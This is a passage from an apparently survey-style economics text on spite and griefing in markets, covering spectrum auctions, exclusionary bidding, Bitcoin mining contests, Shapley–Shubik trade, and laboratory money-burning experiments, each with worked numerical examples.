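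RTR also argues that the spectrum must have been worth more to the winners than they paid, since they all paid less than they had bid. That is a reasonable inference, but the prices depended on rivals' bids for packages those rivals were unlikely to win. In Janssen and Karamychev's example, each company also pays less than its package is worth, 23 rather than 40, yet spite accounts for part of the price. RTR itself accepts that bidders may have wanted to raise their competitors' costs to do better relative to them.

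Israel's 5G auction of 2020 is harder to assess. Aradhye and colleagues report that Cellcom also paid 80% more than Partner, the third group, and that Cellcom's chief executive accused the others of choosing to hurt it. Cellcom challenged the auction while it was still running and later argued in court that the auction's design allowed spiteful bidding, but the court rejected the appeal. The chief executive had a reason to blame rivals, having to explain the result to shareholders, and without the individual bids nobody can tell how much bluffing added to what Cellcom paid.

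Even proof that companies had deliberately raised each other's bills would not prove spite. Janssen and Karamychev point out that a competitor that has paid more for its licences may find it more expensive to finance its network, so raising its bill can be strategic harm. Gretschko and colleagues mention, from their experience of advising bidders, that managers may also worry about their careers if a rival gets similar spectrum for less. Such a manager wants a good relative payoff only because the owners judge performance that way.

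Bidding above value seems to depend on how safe it is. Prices in the British auction of 2013 were relatively low. Janssen and Karamychev suggest this was because the companies were bidding only for additional spectrum and could make do with small packages, which made bluffing riskier. However, prices also differ between countries for other reasons, such as the number of competitors and the state of the economy.

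### Buying to keep a rival out

A company can harm a rival more by winning a licence the rival needs than by bidding up its price. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analysed this in 1982 for patents, which a monopolist may buy just to stop others from using them. Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu later studied auctions with externalities more generally, where bidders care who gets the item if they don't.

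In the market with free production, a monopolist earns 1/4 and two selfish firms earn 1/9 each. Suppose a newcomer can enter only if it wins a licence, which the incumbent doesn't need. The entrant will pay up to 1/9, or about 0.111. The incumbent will pay up to 1/4 − 1/9, or about 0.139, because it would lose that much profit if the entrant won. The incumbent therefore wins the auction at a price of about 0.111 and leaves the licence unused. Its loss from entry would exceed the entrant's gain because competition would reduce the two firms' combined profit.

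Spite increases what the incumbent is willing to pay. Suppose the entrant would otherwise get the licence for free, and that spite affects only the incumbent's bid. An incumbent with rate of sacrifice g will pay up to 0.139 + 0.111g to keep the entrant from getting the licence, which is 0.194 at g = 0.5. At g = 1, the limit is 0.25, the incumbent's entire profit as a monopolist. The entrant's limit is still 0.111. Spite raises the incumbent's limit by less if the entrant would have to pay for the licence, because the entrant has less profit to lose. If the entrant had to pay 0.10, the incumbent's limit at g = 1 would be 0.15.

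Spite can also make exclusion cheaper if the entrant knows about it, because the entrant then expects tougher competition after it enters. An entrant that knows the incumbent has g = 1 and will produce 0.50 expects to earn only 0.0625, so it bids no more than that. The incumbent would lose 0.125 of its own profit if the entrant came in. The gap between these amounts is 0.0625, compared with 0.028 when the incumbent is selfish.

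An entrant is harder to keep out when there are already two incumbents. With three firms, each earns 0.0625, so the entrant will pay up to that amount. Each incumbent loses only 0.049 from its entry, so neither will outbid it alone, although together they would lose 0.097. Spite towards all rivals adds little to what an incumbent will pay, because keeping the entrant out also helps the other incumbent. Even if the entrant would otherwise get the licence for free, an incumbent will pay more than 0.0625 only if g is above 1.

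In Austria, it would have taken two companies to leave the third without spectrum. RTR thinks none of the three seriously tried, since they all reduced their demand during the clock rounds. It concedes that the bids for the largest packages may have reflected the remote possibility of a market with only two operators, whose higher profits would have made the spectrum worth more. That would be a selfish reason for bids that look spiteful. Telekom Austria told investors that the result had "significantly reduced the viability" of a potential new virtual operator, a company that sells mobile service over someone else's network. This shows that the company saw an advantage in keeping out competitors, but not that it bid for that reason.

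*Asymmetric-valued Spectrum Auction and Competition in Wireless Broadband Services* (2013) describes Deutsche Telekom as raising its bid to keep competitors from getting spectrum. The paper models such bidders as spiteful, but a company that expects higher profits after excluding a rival is doing strategic harm.

Raising a rival's bill hurts customers mainly if it leaves the rival with too little money to invest, but excluding the rival harms them directly. In the example with one incumbent, customers' surplus falls from 0.222 to 0.125 if the incumbent wins the licence, and the sum of customers' surplus and profits falls from 0.444 to 0.375. Customers don't take part in the auction, so their loss doesn't affect who wins.

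## Contests for a shared reward: over-investment, concentration and entry barriers

A bidder that pushes up a rival's price moves money from that rival to the seller. In a contest for a shared reward, such as Bitcoin mining, spite wastes the money instead, because every participant pays for its own effort, which may produce nothing of value.

Miners record Bitcoin transactions. Their computers guess at the solution to a puzzle, and the first miner to find it adds the next block of transactions to the record and receives new bitcoins. A miner's chance of winning is its share of all the computing power in use. The network adjusts the puzzle so that a block appears about every ten minutes, however much power the miners use. Buying more machines therefore changes who gets the new bitcoins without creating more of them.

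### The mining game

Cheung and colleagues set the reward to 1 and divide it in proportion to computing power. If a miner buys power x at a cost of c per unit, and the whole network has power X, the miner earns

u = x/X − cx

Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used the same formula in 1980 to model people spending money to win political favours. It is an exact description of mining if miners care only about their average earnings, according to *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2023).

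An extra unit of power raises a miner's share s of the reward by (1 − s)/X, where X is the total power of all miners. This gain shrinks as the miner's share grows, because its new machines also take reward away from its old ones. A selfish miner buys power until the gain equals its unit cost c, so its share is 1 − cX. The shares of the n active miners must add up to 1, so X = 1/c*, where c* is the sum of their unit costs divided by n − 1. Arnosti and Weinberg (2018) prove in *Bitcoin* that this is the only equilibrium without random choices, and that miners whose unit cost is c* or more stay out.

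With four miners and a unit cost of 1, c* is 4/3 and total power is 0.75. Each miner buys 0.1875, receives a quarter of the reward and makes a profit of 0.0625.

### Adding power to hurt the others

Now one of the four raises its power to 0.25, and the others don't react.

| | Power and cost | Share of the reward | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each miner at the equilibrium | 0.1875 | 25% | 0.0625 |
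| The miner that adds power | 0.25 | 30.8% | 0.0577 |
| Each of the other three | 0.1875 | 23.1% | 0.0433 |

The miner loses 0.0048 and the other three lose 0.0577 in total, a griefing factor of 12. Any miner with a rate of sacrifice above 1/12 would prefer this outcome to the equilibrium.

Cheung and colleagues prove that every miner can harm the others more than itself in this way, even if their costs differ. The griefing factor is the total power at the equilibrium divided by the power the miner adds, here 0.75/0.0625 = 12. It stays above 1 until the miner adds as much power as that total. The factor is high because, as in quantity competition, a small step away from an agent's best choice barely lowers its payoff.

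The four miners' losses add up to 0.0625, the cost of the extra machines. Buyers gained from the lower price in quantity competition, and the seller gained in the auctions, but here the extra spending brings no extra reward to anyone. Users may still benefit, since a network with more computing power is harder to attack. Arnosti and Weinberg think it plausible that this would raise the price of bitcoin, an effect the model leaves out.

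A miner can profit from spite if the others know it is spiteful. Suppose one of the four has g = 1/3 and the other three are selfish and adjust to it. They cut their power to 0.16 each, while the spiteful miner buys 0.32 and earns 0.08, more than the 0.0625 it would earn if it were selfish too. Being known as spiteful isn't profitable in such a contest between two equal players, but it can be with three or more, because the others buy less power in response.

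### When the whole reward is spent

If every miner adds power, none gains a larger share. Cheung and colleagues look for an allocation in which no miner can make any single rival lose more than it loses itself, so that all individual griefing factors are below 1. When miners have equal costs, there is only one such allocation, and it is also the evolutionarily stable one. With n miners, each buys n/(n − 1) times as much power as at the Nash equilibrium. In the example, each of the four miners buys 0.25, so together they spend the entire reward and make no profit.

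The weighted objective leads to the same point. The shares always add up to 1, so when a miner gains share, its rivals lose the same amount. A miner with rate of sacrifice g therefore behaves exactly like a selfish miner competing for a reward of 1 + g.

| Rate of sacrifice g | Power per miner | Total spending | Profit per miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.188 | 0.75 | 0.063 |
| 0.1 | 0.206 | 0.83 | 0.044 |
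| 1/3 | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.281 | 1.13 | −0.031 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 1.50 | −0.125 |

The allocation at g = 1/3 is safe only from miners that want to get ahead of each rival or of the average rival. A miner that adds a very small amount of power there still makes the other three lose, in total, almost three times what it loses itself. If it counts their total loss and has g = 0.5, it will add more power, and when all four do so, their combined spending exceeds the value of the reward.

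Total spending can also exceed the reward when large investments are disproportionately effective. In a Tullock contest, each contestant's share depends on its power raised to an exponent r. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, showed that evolutionarily stable contestants with equal costs spend a total of r times the prize, however many there are. At r = 1.2, four contestants would together spend 1.2 on a prize of 1.

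Such behaviour may not last. Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, considers the imitation behind it implausible, because players would sometimes do better by not taking part. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, argues that spending should be compared with the difference between winning and losing rather than with the prize, because in many natural and political contests the losers supply what the winner gets. By that measure, spending is never excessive. The argument works for a group that lobbies to avoid a tax, but less well for mining, where the losing miners don't give the winner any coins.

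Overspending is also poor evidence of spite. According to *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025), contestants who overestimate the effect of their own effort can together spend more than the prize is worth. Mild overconfidence raises spending and strong overconfidence lowers it, but both lead more contestants to enter. Miners who bought too many machines because they expected to do better than average would look much like miners who wanted to hurt each other.

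### From over-investment to concentration

With equal costs, over-investment hurts all miners equally. Cheung and colleagues argue that it also concentrates mining among a few miners, which depends on unequal costs. Suppose the four miners have unit costs of 0.8, 1, 1 and 1.2. The average is still 1, so the total power at the Nash equilibrium is still 0.75.

| Unit cost | Share if all are selfish | Profit if all are selfish | Profit if the cheapest miner adds 0.083 | Profit if all have g = 1/3 |
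|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 0.160 | 0.153 | 0.080 |
| 1 (two miners) | 25% each | 0.063 each | 0.038 each | 0 |
| 1.2 | 10% | 0.010 | 0 | −0.020 |

A miner with unit cost c breaks even when total power reaches 1/c. Total power at equilibrium is 1/c*, so the miner starts to lose money once others add more than 1/c − 1/c*. This margin is 0.083 for the highest-cost miner, 0.25 for the two in the middle and 0.5 for the lowest-cost miner. The lowest-cost miner can therefore wipe out the highest-cost miner's profit by giving up 0.007 in profit, about 4% of its own.

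If all four have g = 1/3, total power rises to 1 divided by the average unit cost, and every miner with above-average costs loses money. Total spending is then 0.94, slightly less than the reward, because the lowest-cost miner still makes a profit. Unequal costs also weaken the guarantee against griefing. By adding a little power, the weakest miner could still make the largest one lose about 1.3 times as much as it lost itself, although it could not improve its position relative to the average rival.

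In this allocation, spite makes everyone buy a third more power, but it doesn't by itself concentrate the market, because each miner's share of the reward is the same as at the Nash equilibrium. Concentration increases only if the miners that lose money leave, and the model cannot show this because each miner chooses its power only once. Cheung and colleagues prove that miners can push their rivals below break-even, but not that the rivals then leave or stay away. The later version, *Griefing Factors and Evolutionary In-Stabilities in Blockchain Mining Games* (Leonardos, Sridhar and colleagues, 2023), calls griefing a "plausible threat" that may lead miners with low costs to invest more.

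Whether one exit leads to others depends on how spite changes as the number of miners falls. Suppose the weakest miner runs out of money and leaves. If the other three keep g = 1/3, the two with a unit cost of 1 earn 0.014 each, and no one else has to leave. But if miners care about their lead over the average rival, g rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when only three are left. The average cost has also fallen to 0.93, so the same two miners now have above-average costs and lose 0.02 each. If one of them leaves, g rises to 1 and the other loses 0.05. That miner could then leave too, and only the cheapest miner would remain.

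The weakest miner might also come back. If the remaining three are selfish, total power falls to 0.71, and a miner with a unit cost of 1.2 can profit whenever total power is below 0.83. Unless restarting is expensive for it, the others would have to maintain more power than selfish miners normally would to keep it out.

A selfish miner might maintain that power if it could install its machines first and commit to using them. If the miner with the lowest costs committed to 0.56 units, its two remaining rivals would install 0.14 each. Total power would be 0.83, just enough to keep the weakest miner out, and the lowest-cost miner would earn 0.22 instead of 0.16. This would be strategic harm, but an observer who saw only the machines could not tell it from spite.

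### Barriers to entry

Over-investment keeps newcomers out because a miner can enter profitably only if its unit cost is below 1/X. When four selfish miners with a unit cost of 1 use a total of X = 0.75, a newcomer's unit cost must be below 1.33. When the four are spiteful, with g = 1/3, they use X = 1, and the newcomer's unit cost must be below their own. As in quantity competition, this protects incumbents only from less efficient newcomers.

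A newcomer that is also spiteful may enter anyway. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) studies contests with a fixed entry cost. Contestants selected by their payoff relative to others enter at least as often as selfish ones, and spend more after entering. Entering at a loss can still improve a contestant's rank if the others lose more.

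In a contest between three players for a prize of 1, selfish players sometimes stay out when entry costs more than 1/9 of the prize. Players concerned with relative payoff always enter unless the cost exceeds 1/6. At that cost, they together pay 0.5 to enter and spend another 1 on the contest, for a total of one and a half times the prize. This qualifies the claim that spite raises barriers to entry, because spiteful incumbents deter selfish newcomers but are less able to deter spiteful ones. The result applies to players with equal costs, so it doesn't settle whether a newcomer with higher costs than the incumbents would enter.

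### Concentration without spite

Arnosti and Weinberg explain concentrated mining by differences in cost, without assuming spite. If one miner's costs are 20% lower than another's and both mine, the lower-cost miner must have at least 20% of the network's mining power. In one of their examples, no miner's costs are more than twice the lowest, yet only seven miners find it worthwhile to mine, and the two with the lowest costs control more than two thirds of the power. Electricity prices vary widely between regions, so cost differences of this size are realistic.

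Economies of scale concentrate mining even when costs are equal. If r is 1.1, a miner with less than one eleventh of the reward would lose money, so at most eleven miners can be active at an equilibrium.

Economies of scale can also protect inefficient incumbents, even when those incumbents don't want to hurt anyone. If r is 2 and two miners with a unit cost of 1 have each bought half a unit of power, a newcomer cannot make a profit even with costs 29% lower.

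Bitcoin mining has become more concentrated, at least among pools, which are groups of miners that combine their computing power and share the rewards. The six largest pools mined less than 65% of blocks in May 2017 and about 90% by December 2025, according to *Így bukik meg a Bitcoin legfontosabb ígérete a számok tükrében* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság. The two largest, Foundry USA and AntPool, now have almost half of the network's computing power. HackerNoon's *Bitcoin Mining's Centralization Threat* cites the analyst b10c, who attributes more than 95% of blocks in 2025 to six pools. Brooks (2026), in *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns*, reports that Binance will close its pool in November 2026, which will move miners to larger operators.

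These figures are weak evidence for the griefing argument. A pool's manager usually doesn't own the machines, while the model is about miners who buy them. Miners also have an ordinary reason to join a large pool, which finds blocks more often and so pays more steadily.

Some cryptocurrencies use proof of stake, which selects participants by how much of the currency they hold instead of how much computing power they have. Arnosti and Weinberg suggest that this could reduce concentration, because the price of a coin varies less between places than the price of electricity.

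Griefing is also possible in proof of stake. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* recounts Vitalik Buterin's argument about networks that cannot determine whether one participant failed to send a message or another failed to receive it. Suppose the network fines the sender 1 and the receiver 2 whenever a message goes missing. A malicious sender then has a griefing factor of 2. Reversing the fines gives a malicious receiver the same factor, and equal fines give both a factor of 1.

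### Many small miners

Cheung and colleagues conclude that griefing is irrelevant when each miner is too small to affect the network. They model a market in which miners have limited capacity and take the return on a unit of power as given. A miner whose costs are below that return already uses all its capacity, so it has no more power to add.

This conclusion depends on how a spiteful miner counts harm. Suppose a thousand equal miners use 0.8 units of power in total, so that each unit earns 1.25. An idle miner with a unit cost of 1.5 would lose 0.25 for every unit it added, while the others would lose about 1.25 between them. The total griefing factor is 5, but each rival loses only 0.5% of what the idle miner loses. A miner that wants to beat the average rival will therefore stay out, while one with g above 0.2 towards the rivals' total payoff will join.

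Small miners still have to choose between cryptocurrencies. Cheung and colleagues propose a proportional response rule, under which a miner divides its resources between coins in proportion to the revenue each one brought in last time. Suppose two coins pay rewards of 3 and 1, the same machines can mine both, and all miners start by splitting their power equally. The first coin brings in three quarters of their revenue, so they move to putting three quarters of their power into it. A unit of power then earns the same on both coins, so no miner has a reason to change the split again. Miners can follow the rule without knowing each other's costs or plans, and Cheung and colleagues prove that it converges for many attitudes to risk, including when some machines can mine only certain coins.

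They also applied the model to four real cryptocurrencies. The results suggest that allocations are more stable when miners spread their risks, when incompatible machines prevent them from switching coins, and when the network grows. These results concern how miners move between coins and don't show whether miners want to harm each other.

Large miners may have trouble finding the equilibrium. Leonardos and colleagues study miners that repeatedly move towards higher profit or jump straight to their best response, and find that neither rule reliably leads to the Nash equilibrium. If five or more equal miners all jump at the same time, they overshoot, because each reacts to a total that the others are about to change. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Elkind and Ghosh, 2024) shows that miners do reach the equilibrium if they adjust continuously.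 Selfish miners that adjust in large steps could therefore over-invest for a time, even without spite.

### Research races and computing capacity

The same mathematics applies to some other contests. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) cites work by Baye and Hoppe on the strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation and patent races. If a laboratory's chance of winning a patent equals its share of total research spending, a spiteful laboratory will overspend just as a spiteful miner does. No one appears to have published a model of this kind for companies that compete for computing capacity or a lead in AI research.

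Such a model would need different assumptions about waste. Extra mining power doesn't produce extra bitcoins, but extra research can bring a discovery forward or lead to a second one, so the public may benefit from the overspending. A company that loses one race can also rent out its computing capacity or use it for something else. If chips are scarce, though, a company that buys more of them can directly deprive a rival of chips, which can't happen in the mining game because any miner can buy as much power as it wants at a constant price.

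## Two-sided markets: when trade shrinks or stops

In the cases so far, spiteful agents mostly harmed their competitors, and customers or sellers often gained. A seller can also be spiteful towards its customers, and the simplest way to harm them is to sell them less. With only a few traders on each side, this can stop trade completely, even when buyers value the goods far more than sellers do.

### The Shapley–Shubik rule

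Lombardi and Tonin study this with a trading rule from Shapley and Shubik's *Trade Using One Commodity as a Means of Payment* (1977). Each seller puts goods into a common pool, and each buyer puts in money. The price is the total money divided by the total goods. Sellers share the money in proportion to the goods they offered, and buyers share the goods in proportion to the money they offered. If the pool has no money or no goods, everyone keeps what they brought.

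Suppose two sellers each offer 10 units and two buyers each offer 20 in money. The price is 2 per unit, and each buyer gets 10 units. If one seller offers only 5 units, the price rises to 2.67 and each buyer gets 7.5 units for the same 20. The seller that held back receives 13.33 instead of 20, and the other seller receives 26.67.

A seller's offer helps the buyers and hurts the other seller. A seller therefore has a reason to offer less if it dislikes the buyers' gains, and more if it dislikes the other seller's gains.

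### Withholding goods from buyers

In the 2018 version of their paper, Lombardi and Tonin give an example with two sellers and two buyers. Each seller starts with 4 units of the good and values each unit at 2/3. Each buyer starts with 4 in money and values x units at √x, so the first small amount is worth far more to a buyer than to a seller. If the traders are selfish, such large gains guarantee an equilibrium with trade. But if each seller also subtracts half of each buyer's utility from its own, nobody trades in the only equilibrium.

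In this example, the rate of sacrifice towards each buyer is *g* = 0.5. Solving the same problem for other values of *g* shows how trade shrinks before it stops. Suppose each seller offers *a* and each buyer pays *b*.

A buyer that pays slightly more gets a larger share of the goods. The extra goods are worth √a/(4b) per extra unit of money, and the buyer stops raising its payment when this equals 1, so b = √a/4. Each buyer pays only a quarter of what its goods are worth to it.

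A seller that offers slightly more gets a larger share of the money, which brings in b/(2a), or 1/(8√a), per unit offered. The seller gives up 2/3 for each unit. The two buyers together gain 1/(2√a), which the seller counts as a loss of g/(2√a). At the best offer these effects balance:

(1/8 − g/2)/√a = 2/3

This gives a = (9/4)(1/8 − g/2)².

| Rate of sacrifice g towards each buyer | Offer per seller | Price | Gain per seller | Gain per buyer |
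|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 1.33 | 0.023 | 0.141 |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 2.22 | 0.020 | 0.084 |
| 0.2 | 0.0014 | 6.67 | 0.008 | 0.028 |
| 0.25 or more | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

The gains in the table count only goods and money. Trade stops at g = 0.25 because the seller's income from an extra unit and the buyers' gain from it grow at the same rate as offers shrink, so if spite outweighs income at one quantity, it does so at every quantity. Large gains from trade don't prevent this, since the more a buyer wants the good, the more a spiteful seller dislikes letting the buyer have it.

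Even mild spite has a strong effect because a seller loses little by withholding a small amount. If one seller in the selfish market cuts its offer from 0.035 to 0.025, it loses about 0.001 and the buyers lose 0.028 in total, a griefing factor of about 25.

Some of the trade would be missing even without spite. If all four traders took the price as given, each seller would sell 0.56 units at a price of 0.67. Selfish traders who know they can affect the price sell only 6% of that amount and obtain 44% of the possible gains.

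When only one seller is spiteful, the selfish seller doesn't make up for the lost sales. With g = 0.25, total sales fall to a quarter of what they are when both sellers are selfish. The selfish seller's gain rises from 0.023 to 0.026, while the spiteful seller's falls to 0.009. At g = 0.5, the spiteful seller stops offering anything, and no equilibrium with trade exists. The remaining seller receives all the buyers' money however little it offers, so it always prefers to offer less. This preference comes from the trading rule, since a lone seller in an ordinary shop would set a high price.

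### Whether the traders themselves would want to trade

The lack of trade in the 2018 example is a market failure even if the sellers' spite counts as part of their welfare. Suppose each seller sold 0.25 units to one buyer for 0.45. That quantity is worth 0.50 to the buyer and 0.17 to the seller, so each buyer gains 0.05 and each seller gains 0.28. With g = 0.5, each seller's spite over the two buyers' gains reduces its own gain by 0.05, to 0.23. The rule can't produce this outcome because buyers would offer only 0.125 for that quantity.

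In the published version of 2019, Lombardi and Tonin instead make all four traders spiteful towards the other side, again with a weight of one half, and the sellers also value the good at its square root. Trade ends when g reaches about 0.21. For values of g between 0.21 and 0.5, all four traders could still gain from some trade, but the rule prevents it. At 0.5, the value the paper uses, it is hard to call the lack of trade a failure by the traders' own standards. Any gain to one trader counts fully for that trader and minus one half for each of the two on the other side, so the four objectives always add up to zero, and no trade can make one trader better off without making another worse off.

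### Spite and altruism towards one's own side

Spite towards a competing seller normally increases trade, as it does in quantity competition. The table compares attitudes that both sellers in the 2018 example might have, each with a weight of 0.2.

| Sellers' attitude | Offer per seller |
|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.035 |
| Spiteful towards each buyer | 0.0014 |
| Spiteful towards the other seller | 0.051 |
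| Altruistic towards each buyer | 0.114 |
| Altruistic towards the other seller | 0.023 |

Lombardi and Tonin nevertheless construct a case in which spite towards another seller eliminates the equilibrium with trade. They give the second seller an unusual need for money, so that its utility falls faster and faster as its income shrinks. Each extra unit from the first seller therefore harms the second seller more than the previous unit did.

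Economists usually find an agent's best choice by looking for the point where a small change in either direction makes no difference to its objective. This works if the objective is concave, meaning that each further step adds less than the last. The first seller's objective isn't concave, and the point this method finds, an offer of 2.46 units, is worse than any other offer nearby. If the others keep their offers fixed, its objective is about 2.8 at that point, 2.9 if it offers all 4 of its units, and 3.0 if it offers nothing. The seller therefore does better by offering nothing, so the only combination of offers that could have been an equilibrium with trade isn't one.

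This example shows that spite between sellers can destroy an equilibrium, but it is weak evidence that spite usually does so. With the simpler preferences in the table, each seller has a single best offer, and buyers benefit from the larger quantity. The example also has only one spiteful seller, whose victim is close to financial collapse. A price war against an indebted firm could fit that description, but it would normally increase the supply of goods rather than eliminate it.

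Altruism towards one's own side can also stop trade. In another of Lombardi and Tonin's examples, the first seller values money at 1 per unit and the second values it at 2. The first seller also adds half of the second seller's utility to its own. When the first seller offers more goods, it takes money from the second seller, because the buyers' total payment is fixed at that point. Each unit of money it takes is worth 1 to the first seller but lowers the second seller's utility by 2, and the first seller counts half of that loss as its own. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the first seller would get no net benefit in return for its goods, and it offers none.

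The first seller's altruism resembles a cartel's restraint, as both protect fellow sellers at the buyers' expense. Lombardi and Tonin prove that trade requires at least one seller to value extra money for itself at least as much as extra money for another seller, after weighting the latter by its altruism. They also prove that if traders are instead altruistic towards the other side of the market, an equilibrium with trade exists whenever the gains from trade are large enough.

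### When every trader is negligible

In a perfectly competitive market, spite may have no effect on trade. *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues, 2011) studies traders who take prices as given, meaning they ignore any effect of their own choices on the price. A spiteful seller of this kind has no reason to withhold goods, because it expects buyers to get the same goods elsewhere at the same price.

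The market has the same equilibria as it would if everyone were selfish, provided that traders always want more for themselves and have separable preferences. Preferences are separable when what other people have doesn't change how a trader ranks its own possible purchases. Weighted spite is separable, because the trader only subtracts a fixed share of other people's utility from its own. Someone who wants a larger car because the neighbour bought one doesn't have separable preferences, and would behave differently from a selfish buyer.

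We therefore cannot infer from ordinary behaviour in such a market that the traders are selfish. The result also assumes that firms maximise profit, but spite could prevent this. Dufwenberg and colleagues describe a firm in which many small shareholders together hold a majority. If they envy the one large shareholder, they might vote against maximising profit, because the profit matters more to that shareholder than to them.

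Spite can still affect whether traders are satisfied with the outcome. In an example that Dufwenberg and colleagues call a "hateful society", two identical people each subtract twice the other's utility from their own. They trade exactly as selfish people would. But if they end up with equal utility, both would prefer that everything they owned had been destroyed, because each dislikes the other's consumption more than they enjoy their own.

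Pradeep Dubey and Martin Shubik reached a similar conclusion for strategic trading in *Perfect competition in strategic market games with interlinked preferences* (1985). They considered an idealised market with a continuum of traders, meaning infinitely many participants who are each too small to affect the totals. In such a market, concern for others need not influence outcomes.

A large finite market doesn't always approach this ideal. Lombardi and Tonin leave open what happens as their model gains traders. In the 2018 example, the result depends on how sellers weigh the buyers' gains. With n sellers and n buyers, each seller offers (9/16)[((n − 1)/n)² − g]², where g is again the weight on each buyer.

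| Number of sellers and of buyers | Offer if selfish | Offer if g = 0.2 towards each buyer | Offer if g = 0.2 towards the average buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.0014 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.369 | 0.209 | 0.351 |
| 100 | 0.540 | 0.342 | 0.538 |
| Very many | 0.563 | 0.360 | 0.563 |

As the number of buyers grows, an extra unit benefits each buyer less but benefits more of them. A spiteful seller that wants to reduce the buyers' total gain therefore has as much reason to withhold units as before, while one that wants to reduce their average gain has almost none. Whether spite is directed at the total or the average also determines whether miners who are each negligibly small over-invest.

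Even sellers that care about the total do little damage in a very large market. At g = 0.2, they sell 36% less than selfish sellers, but the gains from trade fall by only 4%, because the lost sales are mostly those that buyers valued least. Trade stops only if g reaches 1, compared with 0.25 in the market with four traders.

### How much depends on the trading rule

No trade is always an equilibrium of the Shapley–Shubik rule, even if everyone is selfish or altruistic, because a single offer achieves nothing if nobody else offers anything. Spite can make no trade the only equilibrium. Lombardi and Tonin show this with examples, not with a general theorem about spiteful traders. In their model, each trader starts with only one of the two goods, and Lombardi and Tonin don't know whether the results extend to traders who start with both.

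Trade can be efficient even when there are few traders. Dubey and Sondermann (2006), in *Perfect Competition in an Oligopoly (including Bilateral Monopoly)*, analyse a double auction in which traders submit limit orders stating how much they would trade at each price. If these orders have to vary smoothly, the equilibria are competitive even with one buyer and one seller. This result is about market power and doesn't establish what spiteful traders would do under the same rule.

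Direct bargaining also leaves more room for trade. Suppose one item is worth 2 to its seller and 10 to the only buyer, and both know this. If they are selfish, any price between 2 and 10 benefits both. If both have g = 0.5, the seller wants at least 4.67, since a lower price would leave the buyer with too large a gain, and the buyer will pay at most 7.33. The range disappears only when g reaches 1. A narrower range could still cause more negotiations to fail if the two have to guess each other's values.

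Some field evidence suggests that competition hides such preferences. *Does Laboratory Trading Mirror Behavior in Real World Markets?* reports an eBay experiment in which concern for equity, a different motive from spite, strongly affected one-to-one bargaining but was masked when buyers competed.

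## Experiments with people: how common spite is and what brings it out

In a market, spite can look like ordinary competition, so researchers look for it in games where people can destroy each other's money without earning anything. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) pooled 95 such studies with about 24,000 participants. People destroyed someone else's income in about 30% of cases, and on average they destroyed 20% of the maximum possible. The rate ranged from 14% in games where people punish each other after a group project to 60% in vendetta games, where two players take turns stealing from each other.

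These figures don't measure the share of people who are spiteful, because they also include people who acted out of envy, revenge or fear. *Antisocial behavior in experiments* (Sanjaya, 2023) reviews 46 studies and names two main motives, pure spite and the wish to reduce inequality. Whether an experiment can separate the two depends on its design.

### Auctions with a sure loser

In a second-price auction, a bid above what the item is worth to the bidder may be spiteful, but it can also be a mistake or an attempt to win. Karakostas and colleagues left these auctions out of their analysis because they found no clear rule for telling spite from other overbidding. Citing a 2008 experiment by Cooper and Fang, they find it especially convincing that people overbid because they wrongly believe it improves their chances of winning at little cost.

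Overbidding is better evidence of spite when it comes from people who expect to lose, since they have little reason to do it for the thrill of winning. Kimbrough and Reiss mention an experiment in which two bidders knew each other's values, and the one with the lower value overbid more often, though that bidder still risked winning by accident.

Kimbrough and Reiss removed this risk. They had 48 students in Maastricht each take part in 16 auctions, in groups of three. After a first round of bids, everyone learned the highest bid and submitted a final bid, which could not be lower than their first. The highest bidder paid the second-highest final bid. If the leader had bid 100, another bidder could bid up to 99 with no chance of winning. Losers could buy an identical item afterwards at a fixed price, so they often had no reason to compete. Participants were paid for two randomly chosen auctions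 and earned about €15 for the hour.

In 383 of 768 final bids, the participant was not trying to win. Nearly 70% of these bids were at one of two extremes, either unchanged or just below the leader's. Of the 45 participants who had a chance to do harm, five always did as much as they could and six never did any. The amount at stake for the winner made no clear difference.

Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because participants saw the result of each auction and maximum harm became more common over time. Indifference is also unlikely, since indifferent participants would have spread their bids evenly below the leader's. So is revenge, since nobody could tell whether a rival had raised their price. If losers had wanted to reduce inequality, they should have done more harm when they faced a high fixed price, but they did not. The researchers designed the auctions to study how prices form,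 so they had no reason to encourage spite. However, everyone had to enter a final bid, and some may have raised theirs only because there was little else to do.

### Burning money after an unfair start

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) put 116 participants, mostly students, in groups of four. Participants first earned money by betting. In each group, the two whose surnames came first in the alphabet received a gift and extra money to bet with. They had about £11 on average after this stage, while the other two had about £6. Everyone could then pay 2 to 25 pence for each pound of the others' money they wanted to destroy, or "burn".

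In the main sessions at Warwick, 62.5% of participants burned other participants' money, and the average participant lost almost half of their earnings. Misunderstanding the rules explains little of this. Among those who seemed to understand them, an extra spoken explanation reduced the share who burned money from 67% to 58%, but the average loss rose from 46% to 58% of earnings.

Another problem with the rules was that balances could not fall below zero, so anyone who expected to lose everything could burn others' money for free. Zizzo and Oswald reply that burners and non-burners went bankrupt about equally often, 26% and 28% of the time. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the people who expected to go bankrupt may not be the ones who did.

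Inequality is a more serious rival explanation. In *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2000), 80% of those who burned or redistributed money favoured equality of rank, burning at least as much from the richest player as from the second-richest, and at least as much from the second-richest as from the third. The disadvantaged players also targeted gifts more than winnings. Someone who only wanted others to have less would not care how others got their money, so the experiment is better evidence of envy and resentment than of spite.

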